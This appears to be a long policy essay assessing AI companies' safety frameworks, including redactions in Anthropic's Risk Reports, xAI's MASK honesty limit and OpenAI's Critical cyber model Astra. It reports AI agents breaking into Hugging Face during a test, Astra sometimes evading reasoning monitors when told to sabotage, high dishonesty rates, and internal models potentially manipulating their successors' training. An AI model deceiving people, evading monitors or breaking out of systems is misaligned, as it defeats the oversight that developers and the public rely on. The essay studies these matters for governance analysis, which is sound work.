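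The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors, must approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers. Under the policy, reviewers assess the report's evidence and reasoning, and whether the redactions reasonably balance Anthropic's interests against the public's. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings.

Outside review is compulsory only when a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

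A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic could conclude this because its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or because AI progress has reached double its earlier pace, plausibly in large part through automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would think important, so that readers of the public version "could not meaningfully assess" whether they agree with its conclusions.

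Anthropic's CEO, board, trust and Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) can each find that a report is significantly redacted, and employees who have read the full text can raise concerns. But Anthropic alone decides whether its models reach the capability threshold. If it concludes that they don't, it can redact as much of the report as it likes without having to bring in a reviewer.

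The trust can partly close this gap. Since April 2026 it has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, regardless of the models' capabilities, but the review may be private.

### What METR saw in the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic has been willing to publish some embarrassing facts. Its second Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long, and Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that for eleven months it had missed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The section headings that Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report* include one on unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and another on training a model directly on misaligned behaviour.

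METR then reviewed the report's section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked solely from the internal version of the report, which included material Anthropic had withheld from the public. They did not interview staff or inspect Anthropic's systems for the review, which they called "relatively lightweight".

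Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

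The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, including automated checks after the fact, measures that block actions, and the limitations of both. Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples withheld from the public version, which led them to conclude that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave the examples out, since describing what a monitor missed could help someone evade it. But the omission made a safeguard look better than it was, and readers could not have learned this from a notice that Anthropic had redacted something. They needed someone who had seen the missing passages to tell them whether that evidence counted for or against the safeguard.

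The public and private versions also differed on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In public, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

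The figures bear on whether outside review was compulsory, because Anthropic's threshold for automated research also involves a doubling, in that case of the pace of AI progress. They don't show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, which has further conditions. The public version lacked the company's own admission of doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

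### Secrecy and the trusted outsider

Some secrecy is clearly justified. If Anthropic finds a way to trick a model into explaining how to make a biological weapon, publishing the method would do more harm than good. Security weaknesses should also be kept secret, but usually only until they are fixed. Anthropic could then safely disclose more about them.

Trade secrets are harder to judge, because the same fact can be both commercially valuable and important for assessing risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a safety reason if faster competitors would make AI more dangerous. But a company that cared only about its market position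 would want to hide the same information, so the public can't tell from the explanation which motive prevailed.

When a company withholds sensitive evidence from the public, a reviewer with full access can read it and say publicly whether it supports the company's conclusion. Restaurant hygiene ratings similarly inform diners who cannot inspect the kitchen themselves.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic assessing the pace of research, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

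METR could publish that estimate and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much of the assessment they have to take on trust, which in this case is a lot.

Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued against this kind of reliance six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). She accepted that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but thought that they should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. Publishing the evidence would also let rival companies learn from each other's safety work and let independent scientists join the argument. Cotra conceded that intellectual property would force some redactions.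 Even METR's report on how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which she offered as a good example of openness, left out the prompts and code that METR had used.

The blogger Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or family, romantic or household ties to anyone there, but it does not bar friends. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

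METR's published conclusions don't look like those of a captured reviewer. Besides its criticisms in October and November, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's first Risk Report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues and to redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed no conclusions in response to the company's comments, but readers got the full review only because Anthropic chose not to use these powers.

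The terms have since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and the Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported that the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact material, as it did in November.

Giving an independent reviewer full access is therefore a good answer to the security argument, since the public loses little by not seeing a working attack if the reviewer has assessed the danger. It is a weaker answer when a company withholds most of the evidence for commercial reasons, because the public then has to accept the reviewer's judgement on the questions that experts dispute. Anthropic could reduce this problem by requiring a public review whenever redaction is heavy. Under the current policy, a company that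 thinks its models are below the threshold can withhold the evidence that might show otherwise, and no one outside the company has a right to see it.

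## Generality: do the rules cover every model of the same kind?

A safety framework passes the test of generality if its duties apply to classes of model that the company has described in advance, and if the company treats similar models alike. A company can publish a rule in full and still fail this test by deciding one model at a time whether the rule applies, as King Rex did when he settled each dispute separately.

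No two models are identical, so the test needs a standard for deciding which models are of the same kind. Safety frameworks exist to deal with dangerous capabilities, which suggests treating two models as alike if they can do the same dangerous things and people can use them in the same ways. A difference in name, price or marketing matters only if it changes the risk.

Generality concerns whether a framework's rules cover every model of the same kind, not how many risks they cover. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs, because it thought the risks did not fit its criteria. This made the framework narrower but no less general, because OpenAI dropped the category for all its models.

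A rule can also have exceptions and still be general if the company states them beforehand and in general terms. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) allows the company to give "vetted, highly trusted users", such as outside safety auditors, answers that its Grok models refuse to give other people. Readers can see roughly who qualifies and why. An exception deserves more suspicion if the company first announces it when releasing a model that would otherwise break the rule, and critics have accused xAI, Google and OpenAI of making such exceptions.

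### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

xAI published that framework on 20 August 2025, six months after a deadline it had set itself. Its criteria for deploying a system included "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK is a public test of whether a model will lie under pressure. The tester asks a question neutrally to find out what the model believes, then asks it again in a setting that rewards a false answer. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and then contradicts it.

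Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new model. xAI said it intended the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". It also judged the overall risk low because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that xAI had not made the limit conditional on a model's capabilities or use. Brittney Gallagher discussed coding agents in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher wrote that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with these agents, because they act as well as talk.

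The model card supports the critics. In it, xAI acknowledged that people could use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general-purpose chat model, and gave this as its reason for running most of the tests it had run on Grok 4. It left out the tests for political bias, persuasion and sycophancy but kept MASK, the honesty test. So xAI chose the same honesty test for both models but treated them differently once it had the score. Gallagher describes xAI as arguing that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but xAI did not make that argument in the card, which never mentions the limit.

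The critics overlook a clause that might have helped xAI. Near the end of the framework, xAI wrote that for a particular "type of release", the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking abilities, which it might release to trusted parties if this helped defenders more than attackers. xAI published this clause before the case arose, but it fits the case poorly. xAI did not invoke it, and argued that the risk was low rather than that the benefits were greater. The clause also doesn't specify a class of model. If it were read broadly enough to cover Grok Code Fast 1, it would let xAI waive any limit for any release.

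The practical harm may have been slight, because MASK may be a poor measure of the danger. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that a model's tendency to lie on request has almost nothing to do with whether it would pursue goals of its own, and that a limit of 50% would be far too high anyway. These are objections to the rule's substance, and if xAI had come to agree with them, it could have changed the rule for every model.

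When xAI revised the document in December, its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) repeated the honesty limit in the same words, with no exception for coding models. Gallagher reports that another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. By April 2026, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company was measuring honesty on a modified version of MASK. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, drops the limit. xAI now goes ahead with a model if it determines that the risks are acceptable, on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

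### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's dispute was about an upgrade. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the version in force at the time, the company assesses the risks of a new frontier model at its first release and reassesses later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

On 12 February 2026, Google announced a "major upgrade" to Deep Think, its specialised reasoning mode, which spends extra computing time on hard problems (*Gemini 3 Deep Think*). The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google released no model card with it, although it had published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for an earlier version.

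When the Midas Project asked about risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later added that Google's further safety tests had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that, after Google corrected its first statement, its position was that the upgrade did not technically trigger the framework.

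Google's first answer overlooked the purpose of its requirement to reassess "subsequent versions", which is to cover improvements to models the company has already evaluated. Even if Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, Google still had to ask whether its performance had materially increased. Google lists reasoning among the areas it checks for such increases, and the score on this reasoning test had more than doubled.

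The first answer also seems to have been wrong. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher inferred that the new Deep Think had been running on it all along, and Mowshowitz states this as fact. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a full evaluation under the framework, focused on Deep Think mode. If Gallagher and Mowshowitz are right, subscribers used a new frontier model for a week while Google pointed to tests of the previous model.

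Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, offered a defence while people still believed that the underlying model was unchanged. As Mowshowitz quotes him, Brown argued that a model's intelligence now depends on how much computing power the user spends on each question. He said that anyone willing to build the supporting software could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered. He concluded that companies should measure what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing per task, and that a new mode would then add little risk. Mowshowitz replied that if so, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with that much support. He also thought that making that capability easy to use would itself help a malicious user.

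Brown's argument supports a sensible rule for new modes, but it doesn't justify skipping an assessment of a new underlying model. It isn't clear that Google skipped one. Google said it had run extra tests, and the 2025 framework did not require it to publish them. The results it published a week later were fairly reassuring, since the model had reached none of the framework's critical capability levels. The model had passed an early-warning threshold for cybersecurity, but so had Gemini 3 Pro, and Deep Think mode performed worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for computing costs. Google's claim that such a large improvement did not trigger the rule is more open to criticism.

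In April 2026 Google added a second condition to the rule. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment of a later version only if capabilities have materially increased and Google believes the increase could undermine its case for considering the risks acceptable. The 2025 text had given this possibility as the reason for reassessing improved models. If a similar upgrade came out today, Google could accept that performance had jumped and still decline to run the assessment. The change log mentions only "more detail on our risk management process".

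Other parts of the revision make the framework more general. Google now counts versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run, so a new name alone doesn't make a version a different model. It also states an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk. A small private release exposes fewer people, and Google announced the exception without referring to any particular model.

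### GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's scope clause

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, its equivalent of Google's model cards. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get a separate card. Thomas Woodside, a policy analyst at the Secure AI Project, replied that the model's better performance made a safety report more important. OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o, for which it had published a system card the year before.

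Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated the following day, shows how the company now draws the line. OpenAI applies the framework whenever it deploys or updates a system that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. It gives four examples:

- every frontier model, such as o1 or o3, that it plans to release
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including important agents that OpenAI uses only internally
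- any significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as publishing its weights, that makes the earlier reports no longer fit
- minor updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) that turn out to be unexpectedly more capable

OpenAI's framework does not define "frontier model", so OpenAI could decide for itself that GPT-4.1 was not one and did not need a system card. Google's definition is more specific and covers models whose general capabilities "near or exceed" those of its other models. A model that beat GPT-4o but fell somewhat short of OpenAI's best might well qualify under that definition.

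The label also does not quite match OpenAI's promise to publish test results for "major deployments", another undefined class. A model could be a major deployment without being at the frontier if, for example, millions of people used it because it was cheap. OpenAI could therefore be right that a model needs no new tests and still owe the public an explanation of how it reached that conclusion.

Even so, the complaint about GPT-4.1 is weaker than the other two. The model did not exceed any limit OpenAI had set, and a company has good reason to treat a model differently if it is less capable than one it has already assessed. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to models it derives from another model. These ordinarily need no extra safety measures if the original was below High and there is no reason to think that capability has risen significantly. But outsiders had no published comparison of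 GPT-4.1 with a more capable model, so they could not check whether this reasoning held.

The scope clause is quite well drafted because it starts from risk and uses product types only as examples. Its main difficulty is that OpenAI has to judge whether a model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold before running the tests meant to find out. The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision in doubtful cases, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members, and the group doesn't have to announce when it excludes a model. Critics can at least argue about which safeguards a model needed when OpenAI accepts that the framework covers it, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026, but if the group excludes a model, they may never learn that its coverage was in doubt.

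### Models used only inside the company

A model may also pose risks even if its developer never releases it. Anthropic warns that AI systems used heavily within an AI company may have opportunities to manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence the company uses to judge their safety.

Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to cover every model that is publicly available on the report's cut-off date. The report must cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose risks, from misalignment or automated research, that significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis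 of that model within 30 days.

The minimum case is the best part of this test because it depends on what Anthropic is doing with the model, which its employees can observe. The general test is also useful because it requires Anthropic to compare each internal model with models whose risks it has already reported. Anthropic therefore can't escape the duty through a series of unreported improvements, each only slightly riskier than the last.

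But most of the test depends on Anthropic's determination, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls in interpreting the policy. The 30 days also run from the determination, not from the model's first use. If staff began using a model in March and Anthropic concluded in June that it met the test, the analysis would be due in July. Anthropic partly makes up for this by committing to explain, in its next Risk Report, how it decided to deploy such models between reports and whether those decisions still look reasonable.

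Anthropic's test for internal models leaves out chemical and biological weapons, which the company considers when it releases a model to the public. The difference is reasonable because outsiders can't ask an internal model for help with a weapon. It would be harder to defend if someone were likely to steal the weights or if an employee might misuse the model.

Google also defines its most important internal cases by use, singling out "high-risk internal deployments" such as using a model to build internal security infrastructure or to automate AI research. Its 2025 framework had referred instead to large-scale internal use. The change is an improvement, because a small team could do a great deal of damage with a model that controls a security system. The special safeguards still apply only after a model has reached one of the relevant capability levels. xAI's December 2025 framework had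 one sentence on the subject, in which xAI said it reviewed catastrophic risks such as evasion of oversight before "extensive rollout" inside the company.

### A test for exemptions

No company can foresee every model it will build, and sometimes a rule doesn't suit a new one. Outsiders can test whether an exemption is reasonable or just convenient by restating the company's reason as a general rule that names no model, then asking whether the company would accept that rule for its own next model and for a rival's.

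xAI's reason becomes: a developer may ignore its honesty limit for any model that it does not expect people to use widely as a general assistant. xAI was evidently unwilling to adopt this rule for its next model, since it left the exception out when it revised the framework four months later. It would also be an odd rule to grant a competitor, because it would exempt agents that edit files and run programs while binding chatbots that only talk. A narrower exemption, for models that can do nothing except complete lines of code, would be easier to accept. Grok Code Fast 1 would not qualify for it.

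Google's first answer implies that a new mode of an evaluated model never needs a fresh assessment, however much better it performs. To accept this, Google would have to abandon its own rule on later versions. Brown's argument leads to a better rule, that a new mode needs no assessment if the company has already tested the same model with at least as much computing power. Any developer could accept this rule, but it would exempt Deep Think only if the underlying model had stayed the same and Google had tested it thoroughly enough.

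OpenAI's reason passes the generality test most easily. The rule behind it is that a company need not write another full report for a model that is less capable in every relevant respect than one it has already assessed and reported on. OpenAI could accept Google or Anthropic following this rule as long as they published the comparison between the two models, but OpenAI did not publish that comparison for GPT-4.1.

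This test detects favouritism but not leniency, since a company that wanted weak rules for everyone could pass it. A company might also say that it accepts a rule, then drop it when a rival relies on it. To address this second problem, a company that exempts a model can add the exemption to its framework in general terms, and it can publish brief reasons whenever it decides that a model falls outside the rules. Outsiders could then compare its decisions from one model to the next.

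## Prospectivity: was the rule fixed before the case arose?

To pass the prospectivity test, a company has to fix a rule before it knows how its model has scored. A company that applies the same rule to all its models can still fail if it wrote the rule to suit the model it had just finished.

Fuller was concerned with rulers who punish people under laws that did not exist when those people acted. Criminal lawyers worry much less about retroactive changes that help the defendant. In many countries, an offender receives the lighter penalty if parliament reduces it between the offence and the trial. With a safety framework, leniency is the danger. If a company excuses a finished model under a softer rule than the one it had published, people who relied on the published rule lose protection, whereas a stricter rule would harm nobody outside the company. The company also judges its own compliance,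 so it can choose the threshold after seeing the model's results.

A company can end up with a rule made for the case in three ways:

- It changes the rule after the fact, once it has released a model or seen results that the old rule would have counted against it.
- It changes the rule just before the rule would apply, when it can already tell that a model is getting close.
- It leaves the rule blank and says it will fill it in later.

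A change after the fact is the crudest of these and the easiest to detect, because anyone can compare the two texts and their dates. Clear examples are rare. Google narrowed its rule on reassessing improved models two months after the dispute over Deep Think, but it had defended that upgrade under the old wording. A last-minute change is harder to criticise, because the new rule is already in force when the model arrives, so the company breaks no rule. A blank is harder still, because critics have no older, stricter wording to quote. OpenAI's Critical threshold is the best-documented blank so far.

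### The standard OpenAI had not written

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a written standard for models at High but none for models at Critical. OpenAI expected to add one before any of its models reached Critical. If a model reached Critical first, the company would have to "halt further development" until it had specified the standard.

This was a reasonable plan, because the halt gave OpenAI a reason to fill in the blank in good time.

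OpenAI also had warnings. It had committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, which left Critical as the only remaining threshold in that category. OpenAI had been better prepared in biology. When its models approached the High threshold in June 2025, it described the safeguards it was adding, and readers could compare them with the High standard it had published two months earlier.

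### Astra, from July to September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Astra, which OpenAI was still developing, was not involved. On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cybersecurity capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It said it was tightening security around its more capable models and pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

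On 18 August OpenAI gave a longer account. It said that some of Astra's training and testing already met the stricter requirements and was continuing, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives rewards for good results. It said it intended to involve outside organisations as it revised its framework.

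OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks that use known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that some of that material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

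In the same post, OpenAI declared that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, on 3 September, as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI paused several different things in these weeks, for different reasons:

| What OpenAI paused | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running in its research clusters with the ability to execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Immediately after the break-in; OpenAI then restored the work case by case | The Hugging Face break-in |
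| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training | For two weeks after the break-in | Mainly the break-in, though the August statement also mentions the evidence about Astra |
| Work with Astra that fell short of the new security controls | From 7 August, with many workloads still paused on 18 August | The finding that Astra might be Critical |
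| Large training runs for future versions of Astra | Still on hold on 18 August; OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August | OpenAI wanted higher safety and security standards for the training environment |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September | OpenAI gave no separate reason |

Only the pause of 7 August clearly began with the finding about Critical. The press tended to conflate these events. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development, as its framework required. Fortune (2026) described the framework as a commitment to pause development at Critical, then discussed the two-week pause. But OpenAI's September post links the two-week pause to the break-in. OpenAI would have had the same reason to stop and repair its research systems if Astra had been mediocre at hacking,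 so this pause is poor evidence that OpenAI carried out the Critical clause.

### Did OpenAI keep to the clause?

The argument that OpenAI followed its framework rests on the date of the finding. OpenAI has to halt development when a model reaches Critical, but only "until we have specified" the required protections. It did not determine that Astra had reached Critical until 1 September, and by then it had specified many protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of the model's full activity including its written reasoning, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. On this view, OpenAI did not have to halt development on 1 September, and it did more than the framework required by restricting work on Astra in August, when it only suspected that the model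 had reached Critical. OpenAI also never promised to publish the Critical standard, and said only that it expected to update the framework.

The case against is that a model crosses a capability threshold when it gains the capability, whether or not the company has finished its assessment. OpenAI's tests had pointed to Critical since early August, and OpenAI had slowed development but not halted it. It continued some of Astra's training that month, and it restarted a large run for future versions four days before it made the designation.

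For its "Critical standard," OpenAI mostly published a description of what it had done for Astra. Readers could expect something similar to its High standard, which is the set of requirements in its appendix that cover any model at that level.

OpenAI has the better argument about dates, because its framework leaves it to a formal determination whether a model has reached a threshold, and allows time for more tests when the first results leave doubt. Its argument about the standard is weaker. The closest thing to a general rule is in the August statement, which requires monitoring whenever OpenAI trains or tests a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. If the monitors raise a top-priority alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is usable, but it covers only one of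 the safeguards that a Critical model needs.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) said that until the new framework came out, the only number anyone could hold OpenAI to was 20%, the company's estimate of how much extra computing the monitoring takes. The 30-minute limit is more useful to an outsider because OpenAI could violate it.

One of OpenAI's disclosures shows why a written standard would have helped. OpenAI reported at the release that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which the company's internal monitors read. Astra could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI thought the risk acceptable, partly because Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. That may be right, but if OpenAI had written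 down beforehand how reliable the monitoring of a Critical model must be, outsiders could have checked whether Astra met the requirement instead of having only the result and OpenAI's opinion of it.

So even if OpenAI complied with the clause, it did badly on prospectivity. It settled the safeguards after seeing the test results, and it announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI therefore never had a model that it had officially found to be Critical but that still lacked adequate protections. Its engineers may have avoided that gap by working hard through August, but a company could produce the same public sequence of dates by delaying the designation until the safeguards were ready.

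### The missing revision

OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December 2026, three months after it released its first Critical model. OpenAI's post designating Astra still linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the April 2025 version.

OpenAI has published several other documents, but none supplies what is missing. In May 2026, before the Astra tests, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company said then that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, covers containing models during training, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes OpenAI's safeguards from training to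 release.

The most relevant document is *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI posted on 28 September. In it, the company argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and offered some first guidelines. OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

On the same day, OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was now less likely to give up on a task, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Holding back a finished product is costly, so the bar was evidently high enough to delay a release. But OpenAI had not published the bar, so nobody outside the company would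 know if it lowered the bar for the next version.

### Anthropic's changes on the eve of ASL-3

Anthropic made two changes to its safety framework in the spring of 2025, shortly before it first applied its ASL-3 protections to a model. It disclosed both in its change log.

The later of the two concerned theft of a model's weights. Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025, days before ASL-3 did. Until then, Anthropic had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government, from the ASL-3 security standard. The new version excluded every state-compromised insider and every "sophisticated" insider. Anthropic defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill, so the term covers any insider who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore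 no longer had to be able to stop the people best placed to steal the weights, though it still had to guard against other employees.

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that called for ASL-3. The first danger was that many people with basic technical training might get help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets around a model's refusals on many subjects) than through theft. The second was an AI system sabotaging the company's work from inside, which requires no theft.

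These arguments are respectable and apply to any model at that level, but none of them depends on anything Anthropic had just discovered. It could have made them when it revised the policy six weeks earlier, or in October 2024, when it last set out which attackers the standard covered. The delay may be innocent, since people read the details of a requirement most carefully when they are about to have to meet it. Anthropic may equally have found that it would not meet the old standard in time. The public can't tell which, and that is the usual problem with a change made so late.

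Anthropic's policy already set out what to do if the company was going to fall short. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer could have approved interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, and shared the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If no such measures were possible, Anthropic would have had to delete the model's weights. Because it narrowed the standard, the company did not have to consider either step on account of these insiders.

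The earlier change concerned a commitment in the first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. For example, it would work out how to recognise a model that needed ASL-4 before it had an ASL-3 model. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it first used ASL-3. It said that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels, so the old approach would add "unnecessary complexity". Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

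Anthropic kept part of its promise by describing the next thresholds in the March version, one of them in numbers. AI research would count as dramatically accelerated if the effective computing power behind the world's most capable model, a measure that includes better algorithms, grew about a thousandfold in a year. Anthropic estimated the usual growth at 35-fold, so this meant two years of progress in one. But the March version did not specify the response to crossing these thresholds. For the next weapons threshold, Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 protections and planned to say what these were "in a future update". OpenAI's framework has the same gap, since it describes the danger in detail but contains almost nothing about the safeguards.

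Anthropic did set a deadline for the safeguards it had left unspecified. It committed to describing the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it, which is firmer than OpenAI's expectation of an update. But a company may not know what a model can do until it has trained it. OpenAI, for example, found out about Astra from tests on a model that already existed.

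Anthropic's 2023 promise avoided this problem by tying the deadline to an earlier event. If OpenAI had made a similar promise, its Critical standard for cybersecurity would have been due when it released its first High model in February 2026, about six months before the Astra results. Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise wouldn't have applied, because OpenAI has two thresholds in each category and one plainly comes before the other.

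### Can anyone write safeguards for unknown capabilities?

Companies have a serious reason for leaving parts of their frameworks unspecified. Nobody in 2023 knew what 2026 models could do, and a safeguard designed for a predicted danger may be useless against the one that arises. Some of OpenAI's new controls dealt with weaknesses in its own research systems, such as shared services that an attacker could exploit. It would have been hard to list these in April 2025.

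Anthropic's experience supports the objection. In 2023 it required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model able to copy itself and survive without human help. By its October 2024 revision, Anthropic had concluded that the level of ability it first chose did not call for ASL-3, and it turned that threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing. The same revision dropped tests fixed in advance. Anthropic wrote that such tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

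This is a good argument against writing the technical details early, but a rule has other parts. Medicines regulators don't know what side effects a new drug will have, but they can decide years ahead who will assess it, what trials the maker must run, and that the drug stays off the market unless the trials show it is safe. A company can likewise settle the procedure, the kind of evidence required and the default outcome for a model it can't yet imagine.

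When Anthropic gave up fixed tests, it adopted rules of this sort. Version 2.2 required an affirmative case that a model was well below each threshold, and set out what the case must contain:

- an account of the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could use the model to cause harm
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- a demonstration that researchers with an attacker's resources could not get useful results from a version without its safety training
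- a forecast of how much the results might improve before the next round of tests

If Anthropic could not make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would then have to apply the ASL-3 safeguards, and if it could not show they were adequate, it would restrict the model's release and further scaling. None of these steps depended on knowing what the model would do.

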